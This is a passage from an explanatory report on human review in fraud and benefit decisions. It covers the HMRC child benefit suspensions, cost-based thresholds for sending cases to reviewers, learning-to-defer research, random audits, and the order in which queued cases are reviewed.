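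The Reserve Bank of India's April 2026 paper applied the same idea to changes in a customer's protections. Customers with a trusted person on the account would have had to wait 24 hours to replace that person, and elderly or disabled customers would have had to wait just as long to leave the scheme. The paper says that account takeovers are now a negligible part of fraud in India, where most victims make the payment themselves. A delay after a credential reset would therefore prevent little of the fraud there, whereas Singapore's delay for new payees could also help people who have been tricked into paying.

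### Stopping a benefit before checking

People are usually already relying on an account or benefit when an institution closes or stops it. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, describes how the UK's attempt to stop child benefit for parents who had moved abroad went wrong. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, pays the benefit to about 6.9 million families, and parents must generally live in the UK to receive it.

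This was data matching, and the auditors describe no AI model. The Home Office compared child benefit records with data from airlines and gave HMRC a list of claimants who appeared to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks, warning that the data alone could not establish where someone lived. Airlines send passenger details before departure, so the records include people who booked a flight but never took it.

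HMRC ran a pilot in 2024 with a random sample of 200,000 claimants. Matching produced 4,262 possible cases. Experienced staff then checked the payroll tax system for recent wages from a UK employer, which removed 527 people before HMRC contacted them. After some other exclusions, HMRC opened 3,656 enquiries and stopped each claimant's payments when it opened their enquiry. It found 61% of those claimants ineligible.

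When the full programme began in August 2025, the experienced staff were not available, so HMRC used temporary workers. It judged the payroll check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the enquiry, after payments had stopped. The travel data also covered five years instead of one, a change that nobody at HMRC had planned or initially noticed. By October, HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants.

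One family booked a trip to Portugal in 2023, cancelled it because of serious illness, and received a letter two years later, according to The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data*. The Detail's *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK* describes a father who took a five-day holiday in Vienna and flew home to Heathrow. HMRC told him that it had no record of his return. People in Northern Ireland could also appear to have emigrated if they flew out of the UK, then flew back to Dublin and crossed the land border. Of the 826 claimants HMRC investigated there, 744 were eligible, according to a letter to MPs from HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026).

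HMRC told the auditors that staff had made these decisions and suspended the payments manually. Human involvement therefore didn't prevent the errors. Without the payroll records, staff had little to check the travel match against, and could hardly have told whether a family had emigrated or cancelled a holiday.

HMRC stopped opening new enquiries at the end of October. By then it had trained its new temporary staff to do a simpler version of the payroll check, and by mid-November this had restored payments to 5,327 claimants, or 22% of the total. The staff were evidently able to do the simpler check, so HMRC could have spared these families the suspension by using it from the start. The chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee called dropping the checks a "costly error", according to the BBC's *HMRC's suspension of child benefit payments 'cavalier'*.

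Marks told the MPs that HMRC had confirmed about 14,400 of the claimants as eligible and 9,300 as ineligible by 27 July 2026. About 1,600 of the eligible families had to wait beyond December for confirmation. The ineligible group may include some eligible people, because HMRC ended the benefit if a claimant did not reply. HMRC had reduced the ineligible total by about 300 since March, as people asked it to reconsider and sent more evidence.

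The programme did find many incorrect claims, and HMRC puts the savings from this first round at £60 million. But HMRC could have kept nearly all of those savings if it had questioned families before stopping their payments. At 2026–27 rates, a family with two children receives £44.95 a week. If all 9,300 ineligible families had two children and HMRC had paid them for another month, it would have spent about £1.8 million more, or 3% of the savings, and could have tried to recover that as an overpayment.

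HMRC now does roughly this. When it restarted in March 2026, it put the payroll check at the beginning and added ferry and rail data to the flight records. Claimants have a month to reply before HMRC suspends payments, then another month before it makes a final decision. It opened only 50 cases a week at first, and a separate team checked the handling of every one. By late July, HMRC had closed about 650 of almost 4,100 new cases and found nearly half of those claimants ineligible. That rate could still change a lot, since the first cases to close are not a random sample. In the first round, claimants were ineligible in only 8% of the cases closed by December, compared with 39% of those closed by July.

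HMRC repaid eligible families what it had withheld, but some described financial and emotional distress while they were without the money. By April 2026, HMRC had paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation, an average of about £63 each. Claimants had to show financial loss or distress to be compensated, so the low total is poor evidence that the harm was small.

### What reviewers get to see

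A person who reviews an identity case usually has to see private documents. HMRC asked claimants for travel tickets, three months of bank statements, a letter from their child's school and a doctor's summary of their medical records. Bank statements may help show that a claimant lives in the UK, but they also show where she shops, whom she pays and perhaps which clinic she attends. Some claimants, especially those in vulnerable situations, found the demands intrusive and distressing.

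The payroll check would have involved no further loss of privacy for many of them, because HMRC already held the records. HMRC left this check until last, so it demanded sensitive papers from people whose eligibility it could have established itself. The restarted programme asks for two kinds of evidence instead of four and no longer requires letters from schools or doctors. A good automated check can therefore protect privacy as well as save reviewers' time, because fewer people have to send documents.

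NIST requires services to process only the personal information they need and to give privacy training to everyone with access to sensitive data. Services must publish how long they keep biometric data, such as face images, and how they delete it. They also need controls against corrupt employees, since a reviewer who can approve exceptions could sell approvals to criminals.

ID.me argued in comments to NIST that identity services should control the devices and locations their reviewers use. Otherwise, a reviewer working at home could photograph a passport on the screen, and the service might never find out. But strict control of locations would make it harder to employ reviewers at home, which could lengthen queues when demand rises suddenly.

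NIST requires a record of every session with a trusted referee, including the reason for the session, the evidence the applicant presented and the referee's decision. Rejected applicants need these records to contest decisions, and auditors need them to detect careless or corrupt referees. But stored passport scans and selfies are valuable to thieves, and a victim can't change her face as she could a password. A service can limit the damage from a theft by deleting the images once the appeal period ends and keeping only a written note of what the referee saw.

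## Choosing which cases go to a person

Human review takes staff time, keeps the customer waiting and may require them to hand over private documents. Most cases don't justify that. A bank that approves payments below one threshold, refuses them above another and sends the rest to a reviewer can set the two thresholds based on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### What each decision costs

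Suppose a payment has a probability p of being fraudulent. The costs of releasing, refusing or reviewing it depend on six other quantities:

- V, the amount of the payment
- r, the share of V that nobody can recover after a fraud (the expected-loss formula for the £60 shoes used r for the recoverable share)
- m, the share of frauds that the reviewer misses
- f, the share of legitimate payments that the reviewer refuses
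- B, the cost of refusing a legitimate payment
- c, the cost of the review, including the delay

Releasing the payment costs prV on average, and refusing it costs (1 − p)B. A review costs c every time, plus the cost of the reviewer's own mistakes, which comes to c + pmrV + (1 − p)fB. Review is therefore cheaper than release when

c + pmrV + (1 − p)fB < prV, or p > (c + fB) / ((1 − m)rV + fB).

The upper limit comes from comparing review with refusal in the same way:

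c + pmrV + (1 − p)fB < (1 − p)B, or p < ((1 − f)B − c) / (mrV + (1 − f)B).

The review band lies between the two limits. In an invented example, a reviewer checking a £2,000 payment misses 30% of frauds and refuses 5% of legitimate payments. Each wrongful refusal costs £40 and each review costs £8. If 90% of the money would be unrecoverable, the lower limit is 10/1,262, or 0.8%, and the upper limit is 30/578, or 5.2%. At a fraud probability of 3%, releasing the payment would cost £54 on average, refusing it £38.80 and reviewing it £26.14.

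If only 10% of the money would be unrecoverable, the band moves up to between 7% and 31%. A released fraud now costs £200 instead of £1,800, so the bank can release payments that are much more likely to be fraudulent. If a model gives two payments the same 6% probability of fraud, it could be right for the bank to release one and refuse the other, depending on how easily it could recover the money.

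These figures assume that a reviewer is available. When reviewers are scarce, each extra case delays or displaces others, and c should include the cost of this, known as the shadow price of capacity. At r = 0.9, adding £20 for it raises the lower limit to 2.4% and cuts the upper limit to 1.7%. The lower limit is then above the upper limit, so the band disappears. The bank should then release payments below 2.2%, where release and refusal cost the same, and refuse the rest.

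| Payment | B | c | Release below | Refuse above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £2,000, r = 0.9 | £40 | £8 | 0.8% | 5.2% |
| £2,000, r = 0.1 | £40 | £8 | 7.0% | 30.6% |
| £2,000, r = 0.9 | £40 | £28 | 2.2% (no band) | 2.2% |
| £2,000, r = 0.1 | £40 | £28 | 16.7% (no band) | 16.7% |
| £45,000, r = 0.9 | £3,000 | £8 | 0.6% | 18.9% |

Review helps most at the point where release and refusal cost the same, which is p = B/(rV + B). If it doesn't pay there, it doesn't pay anywhere. So a band exists only if

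c < (1 − m − f) × rVB/(rV + B).

The factor 1 − m − f measures how well the reviewer tells fraudulent payments from legitimate ones. A reviewer who decided by tossing a coin would miss half the frauds and refuse half the legitimate payments, so the factor would be zero and even a free review would be worthless. For the invented reviewer, the factor is 0.65. The fraction after it is always smaller than B. With B at £40, a review is therefore worth less than £26 however large the payment, because refusing is a cheap way to avoid the risk.

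That result depends on B being realistic. If the bank refuses the couple's £45,000 house deposit, they could lose the house. If B is £3,000 (another invented figure), the band runs from 0.6% to 18.9%, and the bank could spend up to about £1,800 on a review before refusing or releasing the payment without one became the better choice. A bank that counted only its own costs, such as a lost fee and the time spent on an angry phone call, would refuse far too many such payments.

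The choice of r raises the same problem, because the formula's result depends on whose harm is counted. A bank that owes the victim no refund could set its own r close to zero, and under the formula it would then release nearly everything.

### The reject option and calibrated scores

The oldest version of this idea is the reject option, in which a model makes no decision when its prediction is too uncertain. Leitão and colleagues trace it to C. K. Chow's 1970 work. The reject option is a special case of the cost comparison above. Suppose both kinds of error cost 1 and the reviewer never makes a mistake, so m and f are zero. The band then runs from c to 1 − c. If a review costs a tenth as much as an error, the model sends every case with a probability between 10% and 90% to the reviewer.

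That band is centred on 50%, where the model's prediction is least certain. The band for the £2,000 payment is much lower. A review is worthwhile even at a fraud probability of 3%, because a missed fraud costs 45 times as much as a wrongful refusal. At 50%, the bank should refuse the payment without a review. At least where the costs are this unequal, a fraud team should not choose cases for review just because the model is uncertain about them.

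The thresholds also require the model's scores to be calibrated, so that, for example, about 3% of the payments it gives a 3% chance of fraud turn out to be fraudulent. A model that halved every probability would still rank the payments correctly, but a bank applying the 0.8% threshold would release payments with a true fraud probability of up to 1.6%.

If the model gives the £2,000 payment a 0.5% chance of fraud when the true figure is 2%, the bank releases it at an expected cost of £36, when a review would have cost about £21 in total. Fraud models are prone to misstating the probability of fraud because developers often remove most of the legitimate payments from the training data so that fraud makes up enough of it. The model's probabilities are then too high unless somebody corrects them. A score from 0 to 99 may not be meant as a probability, so to interpret a score of 71, a bank has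 to look up how often past payments with that score were fraudulent.

Even a calibrated probability is an average over cases like those the model has already seen. If the model has seen 100,000 small transfers to a known landlord, a fraud probability of 0.1% for another one is based on ample evidence. If a new kind of scam produces a payment unlike anything in the training data, the same 0.1% is a guess, and the number alone doesn't show the difference. Low confidence means that similar cases have gone both ways, but an unfamiliar case has few similar cases to go by, so a model can be very confident about it and still be wrong.

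To catch unfamiliar cases, a bank needs a second measure, such as how far a payment lies from the training examples. Deng notes that existing methods for holding back a model's decision use either confidence or novelty. An unfamiliar case is probably worth a reviewer's time, but a novelty test alone would produce many false positives because most unusual payments are legitimate.

### Who is likelier to be right?

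The cost formula treats m and f as fixed, as if the reviewer were equally good at every case. But a reviewer might easily spot a forged invoice and have little idea whether an overseas property investment is real. Learning to defer estimates how likely the model and the reviewer each are to be right about a case, and passes it to the reviewer only if the reviewer is more likely to be right.

The two rules can select different cases. Suppose the model has a 60% chance of being right about one case and the reviewer has a 55% chance. On another case, the model has a 90% chance and the reviewer has a 97% chance. A rule based on the model's confidence would send the reviewer the first case, even though he is slightly less likely than the model to get it right. Learning to defer would send him the second, because he is more likely than the model to get that one right.

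David Madras and two colleagues introduced the method in 2018 for a single human expert. As Leitão and colleagues describe it, two neural networks train together, one to decide cases and the other to decide whether to pass them to the expert. The training penalty is the model's error if the system keeps a case, and the human's error plus a fixed amount if it passes the case on. Training can therefore give less weight to the first network's errors on cases that the second will probably pass on.

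This specialisation is a problem for a bank when many reviewers are absent, because the model then has to decide cases it never properly learned to handle. Reviewers also commonly see the model's score when they decide, even though the score is least useful on the cases they receive.

Collecting the training data is an even bigger obstacle. Early versions for teams needed every reviewer's decision on every training case, so a team of ten would get through only a tenth as many cases as if they had divided them up. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) tries to reduce this work by asking only some of the experts about each training case, which means also deciding whom to ask.

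A rule that assigns every case to the best reviewer tends to choose the same person repeatedly. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026) describes this as a common problem, with a few experts getting most of the cases. If one analyst is better than her colleagues at everything, the rule sends her the entire queue. It would be more sensible to give her the cases her colleagues are most likely to get wrong.

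### Sharing cases among a team

Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, address these problems with a system called DeCCaF. Most of them work at Feedzai, a company that sells fraud-detection software. The system has three parts:

1. A classifier estimates the probability that a case is fraudulent.
2. A model of human error estimates how likely each analyst is to be right about it.
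3. An assigner distributes a batch of cases among the analysts and the classifier.

The model of human error uses the details of a case and the identity of an analyst to predict whether that analyst would decide correctly. One model covers the whole team, so it can learn from everyone's decisions which kinds of case are hard while still allowing for individual differences. It needs only one analyst's decision on each past case, which is what a bank's ordinary records contain, but it also needs the correct answer for each case.

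The classifier and the model of human error are both trained with more weight on cases where a mistake costs more. The assigner then distributes cases to maximize the total estimated chance of correct decisions, while sending each case to exactly one decider and giving nobody more cases than they can handle in that batch.

Assigning cases as a batch can produce more correct decisions than assigning them one at a time. Suppose Ana and Ben can each take one case. Ana has a 95% chance of being right about the first case and 90% about the second. Ben has 90% and 60%. If the system takes the cases in order and gives each to the best available person, Ana gets the first and Ben gets the second. The expected number of correct decisions is then 1.55. Giving Ben the first case and Ana the second raises it to 1.80. With thousands of cases, the number of possible assignments is enormous, so the system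 searches under a time limit. On the computer used in the experiments, searching for more than 60 seconds brought no significant improvement.

Capacity enters only at this last stage, so the bank doesn't have to retrain anything when an analyst goes on holiday.

DeCCaF was tested on a public dataset of one million synthetic bank account applications, generated from anonymised real ones. About 1.1% are fraudulent. The assigner handled only applications that an alert model had flagged as suspicious. At the stricter of two settings, the alert model flagged about 5% of legitimate applications and caught 52% of the fraudulent ones. Nearly half the fraudulent applications therefore never reached the assigner, so distributing the alerts better could not have caught them.

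No public dataset contains enough decisions by real fraud analysts, so the researchers simulated nine analysts for each scenario. To generate each analyst's decisions, they took the correct answer to each case and flipped it with a probability that depended on the details of the application and the alert model's score. The analysts differed in which details affected their decisions and in how accurate they were. For training, the researchers assigned each past alert to one analyst at random, which produced about 2,900 decisions per analyst.

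Six scenarios combined two alert rates with three assumptions about cost. Under the middle assumption, accepting a fraudulent application cost about 17.5 times as much as rejecting a legitimate one. Each scenario had 25 tests, which varied the training data and the analysts' capacities. The classifier and the nine analysts each had to take roughly a tenth of the alerts.

At the stricter alert rate and the middle cost setting, DeCCaF's mistakes cost 3.4 units per 100 alerts, where one unit is the cost of one missed fraud. Mistakes cost 4.0 units when alerts were assigned at random, 4.58 when the classifier handled them all, and 3.63 with a method that trained a separate model for each analyst. DeCCaF did significantly better than that last method in five of the six scenarios, and the sixth was inconclusive.

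The paper's abstract reports an average cost reduction of 8.4% without naming the comparison. The rounded results for the six scenarios give a reduction of about 8.8% against the rival and 12.6% against random assignment, so the 8.4% probably refers to the rival. The 12.6% figure is presumably more relevant to a bank that now assigns alerts at random.

The model of human error was the weakest part of DeCCaF. In the two scenarios where a missed fraud was most expensive, the model was slightly worse than chance at ranking how likely analysts were to be right. DeCCaF still cut costs by 15% compared with the competing method in one of these scenarios, perhaps because it chose well which alerts to leave to the classifier. In the other, it did no better than random assignment.

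### What invented analysts can't show

Some of the benefit of using people was built into the experiment. Each analyst's mistakes had to cost at most 70% as much as rejecting every alert. At the stricter alert rate and the middle cost, the classifier's mistakes cost 96% as much as rejecting every alert, so the analysts were bound to look better than the classifier. The experiment can compare ways of sharing work among these analysts, but it can't show whether human review is worth a bank's money.

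The simulated analysts also make mistakes according to a formula that uses the same data as the models, which should make their errors easier to predict than a real person's. A real reviewer might phone the customer and learn that the bank details arrived by email. Reviewers also get tired, copy colleagues or change their minds about a type of case after one bad experience, and little of this appears in the application form. The simulation does vary how much analysts rely on the alert model's score, but its designers chose those levels of reliance.

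An earlier study of the same task shows that the gains can be fragile. *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023) created 50 synthetic analysts and compared assignment methods under different batch sizes, capacities and absences. The simplest method declined the 5% of applications with the highest scores, sent the next highest to analysts at random until they reached capacity, and accepted the rest. With the full mix of analysts, it beat both methods based on predicting who would be right. Its total cost was 746 to 768, compared with 765 to 790 for the other two and 918 for the model alone.

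The result reversed for some teams. When every analyst relied heavily on the model's score, paid attention to only a few details, or was biased against older applicants, the better of the two predictive methods performed best. The authors suggest that such analysts are easier to model. They also suspect the training data contained too few frauds to estimate how often each analyst would miss one.

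The synthetic analysts from that project are now part of a public test set, which Alves, Leitão and colleagues describe in *A benchmarking framework and dataset for learning to defer in human-AI decision-making*. Feedzai (2025) announced the paper's publication in *Scientific Data*. According to the abstract, the synthetic analysts resemble real experts in how consistent they are and how often they agree with each other. This is somewhat reassuring, though two groups can agree equally often and still make quite different mistakes. The abstract also says that the ranking of the methods changes a lot depending on which analysts are available. A bank could hardly choose a method from these results without testing it on its own staff, and the 2023 paper says that a real system would need data from real experts.

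Real staff would also react to the system. If the assigner keeps giving the hardest cases to the best analyst, her error rate rises, and a manager who looks only at error rates may conclude that she has got worse. Alves and colleagues propose giving everyone some randomly chosen cases, to compare analysts fairly and collect new training data. Analysts' abilities also change, but most methods estimate them only once, from old records. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) studies how to keep updating these estimates during normal operation without exceeding anyone's capacity.

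### The outcomes nobody sees

All these methods learn from past cases labeled with the correct answer, but when a bank blocks a payment, it never finds out whether the payment was fraudulent. Researchers call this the selective labels problem because the bank's decisions determine which cases get labeled.

A model can keep blocking legitimate payments for years after the fraud it learned from has ended. Suppose it learns from a brief wave of fraud to block all first payments to a certain foreign bank. The fraudsters move on, and only honest customers still make such payments. Because the model blocks them all, its records never contain the completed legitimate payments that would correct it. If the bank that runs the model labels each blocked payment as fraud when retraining it, the error gets stronger.

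Human review only partly helps a bank learn which payments are fraudulent. The bank eventually finds out whether a reviewer was right to release a payment, but when he refuses one, it has only his opinion and perhaps a complaint from the customer. A model trained to treat refusals as confirmed frauds would learn to copy reviewers' mistakes.

Leitão and colleagues mention several partial remedies. One is to fill in the missing answers where experts agree. Another is to compare decision-makers on two things a bank can observe, the share of payments each refuses and the share of frauds among those they let through. If two reviewers receive similar cases and each refuses 10%, the one who lets through fewer frauds is probably better. The comparison doesn't show how many of either reviewer's refusals were mistakes.

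In other settings, feedback is instead missing for the cases the model handles itself. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that answers questions and can pass them to experts. If the system accepts the model's answer, it never learns whether the answer was right. It learns only from the questions it defers, and only once an expert reaches them in the queue.

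This can lock in an error when a system relies too quickly on its early estimates. If the model's first few answers on one type of case happen to be right, the system rates the model as reliable on that type, stops sending those cases to a person and never gets the reviews that would correct the rating. Their algorithm avoids this by using the lowest estimate of the model's accuracy that is reasonably consistent with the reviews so far. The estimate starts at zero and rises as correct answers accumulate, so the system defers many cases at first and fewer later. The algorithm also takes the length of the queue into account.

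The paper assumes that experts are always right, which isn't true of fraud reviewers. But its general lesson still seems to apply: some reviews are worth doing for what can be learned from them, even if the case itself wouldn't justify the cost. The formula for the review band omits this benefit.

Fraud is often discovered late, so a bank deciding today which payments to release automatically is relying on outcomes from a period when criminals may have been using different methods.

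### Random audits

In August 2026, Deng proposed a framework for dealing with both problems, called freshness-constrained audit capacity (FCAC). It lets a model decide cases automatically only once there is enough recent evidence that the model makes few mistakes on them. The evidence comes from random audits. Each payment has the same known chance of selection, say 10%, and a selected payment gets a full check whatever the model would have done with it. Because the selection is random, the audited payments are a fair sample of the ones the bank would otherwise know nothing about.

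For each possible threshold, the framework goes through these steps:

1. It counts the audited payments on the automatic side of the threshold whose true outcome is now known, and the errors among them.
2. It calculates an upper bound on the error rate, which is higher when there are fewer audits.
3. It adds an allowance for the age of the evidence, equal to the average age multiplied by L, the fastest rate at which the bank believes the error rate could rise.
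4. It permits automation only if the total is within the bank's limit.

If several thresholds pass, the framework chooses the one that automates the most payments. Everything else goes to reviewers.

On one day of online purchases in Deng's test, for example, the framework had 6,643 approval-side audits with known outcomes, with an average age of 15 days. Of the audited payments, 85 (1.3%) were fraudulent, and the upper bound was 1.906%. With no allowance added for age, this was below the 2% limit, so the framework permitted automatic approval. It approved 2,777 of the day's 3,267 purchases, and 41 of those approved (1.5%) later turned out to be fraudulent.

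A stricter limit requires many more audits. Even if the audits find no errors, a single test at 95% confidence needs 149 of them to show that the error rate is below 2%, and 2,995 to show that it is below 0.1%. If the allowance for age uses up half of the 2% limit, the test needs 299 audits instead of 149. The framework tests many thresholds over many periods, so it needs more audits than a single test does.

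Deng proves that something like the allowance for age is unavoidable. Two banks could have identical records up to this morning, yet every payment the model approves today could be legitimate at the first and fraudulent at the second, where criminals found a loophole overnight. Today's outcomes won't be known for weeks, so nobody can tell the banks apart from the scores or past audits. Any procedure that permits automation at the first bank will therefore also permit it at the second. Past data can't guarantee today's error rate unless the bank assumes some limit on how fast things can change.

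The bank has to choose that limit before it looks at the audit results. In one of Deng's simulations, a bank that assumed no change when the risk was rising could wrongly permit automation almost every time. A bank that assumed half the true rate of change wrongly permitted it in up to 61% of runs, compared with about 4% for the correct rate. A bank that assumed one and a half times the true rate very rarely permitted automation wrongly, but it permitted safe automation only 1.2% of the time, down from 29.5%.

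### Automation and workload

Deng tested the framework on three public datasets: online purchases (IEEE-CIS), two days of European card payments (ULB-Worldline), and Bitcoin transactions that researchers had labelled as licit or illicit (Elliptic++). The main results assume that the error rate doesn't change over time:

| Dataset | Limit on fraud among approvals | Audit rate | Decided automatically | Reviewed by a person |
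|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS | 2% | 10% | 84.4% | 24.1% |
| ULB-Worldline | 0.1% | 20% | 67.4% | 46.0% |
| Elliptic++ | 2% | 30% | 81.3% | 43.1% |

The last two columns add up to more than 100% because some cases count in both. For example, a person also checks a purchase that the model approved automatically if the audit selects it. On IEEE-CIS, the model left 15.6% of purchases to reviewers, and the audit selected about a tenth of the 84.4% the model had decided, or another 8.4%, for a total of 24%. The other two rows are calculated the same way. On the day with 3,267 purchases, reviewers decided 490 cases and audited 308 more, a total of 798.

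More auditing can reduce reviewers' work or add to it. On IEEE-CIS, people reviewed 27.0% of purchases at an audit rate of 5%, 23.2% at 10% and 37.6% at 30%. The 5% rate gave the framework too little evidence to automate much, while at 30% the audits themselves took up the reviewers' time.

A large bank might need to audit a much smaller share of its payments, because the number of audits required depends mainly on the limit and the age of the evidence, not on payment volume. A thousand audits a day is nearly a third of 3,267 purchases but only 0.1% of a million. The workloads in the table are probably too high for a bank that size.

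The automation rates are probably too optimistic, because fraud changes. If the bank allows for the error rate on IEEE-CIS rising each day by 1% of the limit (0.02 percentage points), automation falls from 84.4% to 53.0%. At 2.5% a day it falls to 5.4%, and at 5% no decisions are automated. Deng also tested the framework on synthetic bank account applications, expecting it to send everything to reviewers once the allowance reached 10% of the limit a month. It still automated 99.2% of them, so a bank can't assume one allowance will suit every kind of case.

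The framework permitted automatic blocking only on the Bitcoin data. In the two sets of card and online payments, there was never enough evidence that at most 5% of blocked payments would be legitimate. Banks and merchants routinely block such payments automatically, and many may have no better evidence.

The limits apply to the number of frauds, not their value. Among the automatically approved card payments in the ULB data, fraud's share of the total value was about three times its share of the number of payments.

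Deng's audits were simulations that looked up the recorded answer. A real auditor would have to find it, which may be difficult for a blocked payment because the customer may not answer the phone, and fraud victims often insist that the payment is genuine. The bank could release a random sample of blocked payments and wait to see which were fraudulent, much as Stripe alters a small share of its scores. But evidence is hardest to collect for the decisions that most need it, because this experiment is reasonable for a £60 pair of shoes but would risk a customer's savings on a £45,000 instant transfer.

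## The order in which flagged cases are reviewed

After a bank has chosen which cases to review, it has to decide what order to review them in. The order matters most when reviewers can't reach every case in time, because it then affects which frauds the bank stops, which customers wait and which cases nobody opens.

A queue could follow any of these rules:

- **First come, first served:** the oldest case goes first.
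- **Highest score:** the case most likely to be fraudulent goes first.
- **Highest value:** the largest payment goes first.
- **Highest expected loss prevented:** the case where a review would save the most money on average goes first.
- **Highest loss prevented per reviewer minute:** this takes the same saving and divides it by the length of the review.

### Three cases, five orders

Suppose three held payments are waiting for one reviewer, who catches 70% of frauds. As before, r is the share of the money that nobody could recover after a fraud, here 0.9. Reviewing a payment then prevents an expected loss of p × V × 0.9 × 0.7, where p is the probability that the payment is fraudulent and V is its amount.

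| Case | Amount | Probability of fraud | Review time | Expected loss prevented | Per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £10,000 | 4% | 10 minutes | £252.00 | £25.20 |
| B | £800 | 30% | 4 minutes | £151.20 | £37.80 |
| C | £3,000 | 15% | 12 minutes | £283.50 | £23.63 |

Ranking the cases by score gives the order B, C, A. Ranking by value gives A, C, B; by expected loss prevented, C, A, B; and by loss prevented per minute, B, A, C. First come, first served gives a fifth order, A, B, C, if the cases arrived alphabetically.

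If the reviewer has 14 minutes left in his shift, the per-minute order lets him finish B and A, which prevents £403 of losses on average. If he starts with C, he has time for nothing else and prevents £284. The per-minute order isn't always best. With 16 minutes left, he would still review B and A and then sit idle for two minutes, although he could finish B and C and prevent £435. In a queue of hundreds of short cases, a few idle minutes at the end of a shift matter little.

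### The cμ rule

The per-minute rule is closely related to the cμ rule (pronounced "c-mu") from queueing theory, which is to take the case with the highest c × μ first. Here c is the cost of keeping a case waiting for one minute, and μ is the rate at which a reviewer finishes cases of that kind, so μ is 1/4 per minute for a four-minute review. Van Mieghem (1994), in *Dynamic Scheduling with Convex Delay Costs*, credits Smith with first suggesting the rule for a fixed set of jobs, and Cox and Smith with what seems to be the first proof for a queue where new jobs arrive at random.

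If the reviewer takes case i before its neighbour j, j waits an extra 1/μᵢ minutes, which costs cⱼ/μᵢ. If he takes j first, i waits an extra 1/μⱼ minutes, which costs cᵢ/μⱼ. Taking i first is cheaper when cⱼ/μᵢ < cᵢ/μⱼ or, multiplying both sides by μᵢμⱼ, when cⱼμⱼ < cᵢμᵢ. Any order that breaks the rule therefore contains two neighbours that the reviewer could swap to save money.

To apply this to the three payments, suppose each minute of waiting adds one percentage point to the chance that a payment goes out before anyone reviews it. Waiting then costs £2.52 a minute for A, £1.51 for B and £2.84 for C, and the five orders compare as follows:

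| Rule | Order | Expected cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | A, B, C | £55 |
| Highest score | B, C, A | £52 |
| Highest value | A, C, B | £62 |
| Highest expected loss prevented | C, A, B | £64 |
| Highest loss prevented per minute | B, A, C | £50 |

Ranking by expected loss does worst here because it makes the other two cases wait 12 minutes for C. The per-minute rule does best because every payment has the same chance of becoming unrecoverable in a given minute. Each minute of waiting therefore costs the same fraction of the expected loss in every case, so the per-minute rule and the cμ rule give the same order.

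Buyukkoc, Varaiya and Walrand (1985), in *The cμ Rule Revisited*, proved that the rule is optimal for any pattern of arrivals, but under restrictive assumptions:

- There is one server, which corresponds to one reviewer.
- The cost of waiting for each type of case never changes.
- A review is equally likely to finish in the next minute however long it has already taken.
- The reviewer can drop a case at any moment to start another.

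Most of these assumptions don't hold for a fraud team. It has several reviewers, and they can't easily hang up on a worried customer to deal with a larger payment. The most serious problem is the assumption that waiting has a constant cost, since a hold usually protects the money completely until it expires.

### A hold that is about to expire

Now suppose A's hold runs out in 12 minutes, after which the bank releases the payment by default, and the holds on B and C last all day. If the reviewer starts with B, he finishes it after 4 minutes and would finish A after 14, two minutes too late, so the bank loses the £252 that reviewing A would have saved. If he starts with A, he finishes it with two minutes to spare, then does B and C, and the bank gets the full benefit of all three reviews. A must therefore go first, although it has the lowest score and B prevents more loss per minute.

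A case's latest safe start is its expiry time minus the time needed to review it. Case A's is two minutes away. A queue could rank cases by loss per minute but move a case to the front when its latest safe start approaches. Sorting by deadline alone would be a mistake in an overloaded queue, because the reviewer could spend all day on small cases that are about to expire while larger ones expire unreviewed.

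Van Mieghem's version of the rule allows the cost of waiting to rise with time. It uses the cost per minute at a case's current age, and he showed that it comes close to optimal when a system runs near full capacity and costs only rise. But it handles deadlines badly. Li, Gurushankar and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Upon the generalized cμ rule*, point out that a job whose cost is zero until its deadline gets no priority until the deadline has passed. By then, a held payment can no longer be stopped.

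Their alternative ranks a case by μ times its expected cost at a random later age. That age is on average 1/(μ − λ) beyond the case's current age, where λ is the arrival rate for cases of that type. If a reviewer can finish six such cases an hour and three arrive, the average gap is 20 minutes. If five arrive, it is an hour, because a reviewer with a busier queue has to start sooner to meet the same deadline.

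In one of their simulations, 90% of the jobs were short ones with a deadline and the rest were longer ones with a low, steady cost of waiting. The look-ahead rule did better than Van Mieghem's rule, and first come, first served was by far the worst. Putting every job with a deadline first did as well as the look-ahead rule, so a bank might get most of the benefit from a much simpler rule. That simpler rule did noticeably worse in another simulation, where both types of job had deadlines.

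Waiting to review a case is sometimes useful because it reveals how much harm the case is likely to do. Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues (2025) study this in *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs*, using social media posts awaiting human review, where harm depends on how many people see a post. In their example, one text post and one video arrive in each period, and a reviewer can check only one post per period. An unreviewed text post does 2 units of harm in each of five periods. An unreviewed video does 3 units in the first period, and is then equally likely to stop spreading or to go viral and do 6 units in each of the next four.

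A video ranks above a text post on both current and expected total harm, so the usual rules always review the video and leave every text post unreviewed. This allows 10 units of harm per period. A better policy waits one period after each new video appears, then reviews it only if it has gone viral. Half the text posts then get a review, and total harm falls to 8 units per period, with 3 from the video and an average of 5 from the text.

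A practical version of this idea saved 11% to 20% of reviewer hours in simulations that used real YouTube viewing figures and made-up probabilities that a video broke the rules. Two of the four researchers work at Meta, which has a queue of this kind. None of the data came from finance, but a bank watching a suspicious new account with no money in it is in a similar position, since the first transfers may show whether the account is worth reviewing. A bank gains nothing by waiting to review a single instant transfer, because it learns more only after the money has gone.

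### Money-laundering alerts

Reviewers usually see a money-laundering alert after the money has moved, so they rank alerts by investigative yield, meaning how many guilty accounts they can expect to find in the time they have. Delay still matters, because a criminal can keep using an account while its alert is in the queue. This harm builds up steadily, so it fits the cμ rule better than the harm from holding a payment does. But a bank would struggle to put a price on it, because the laundered money is seldom the bank's own loss.

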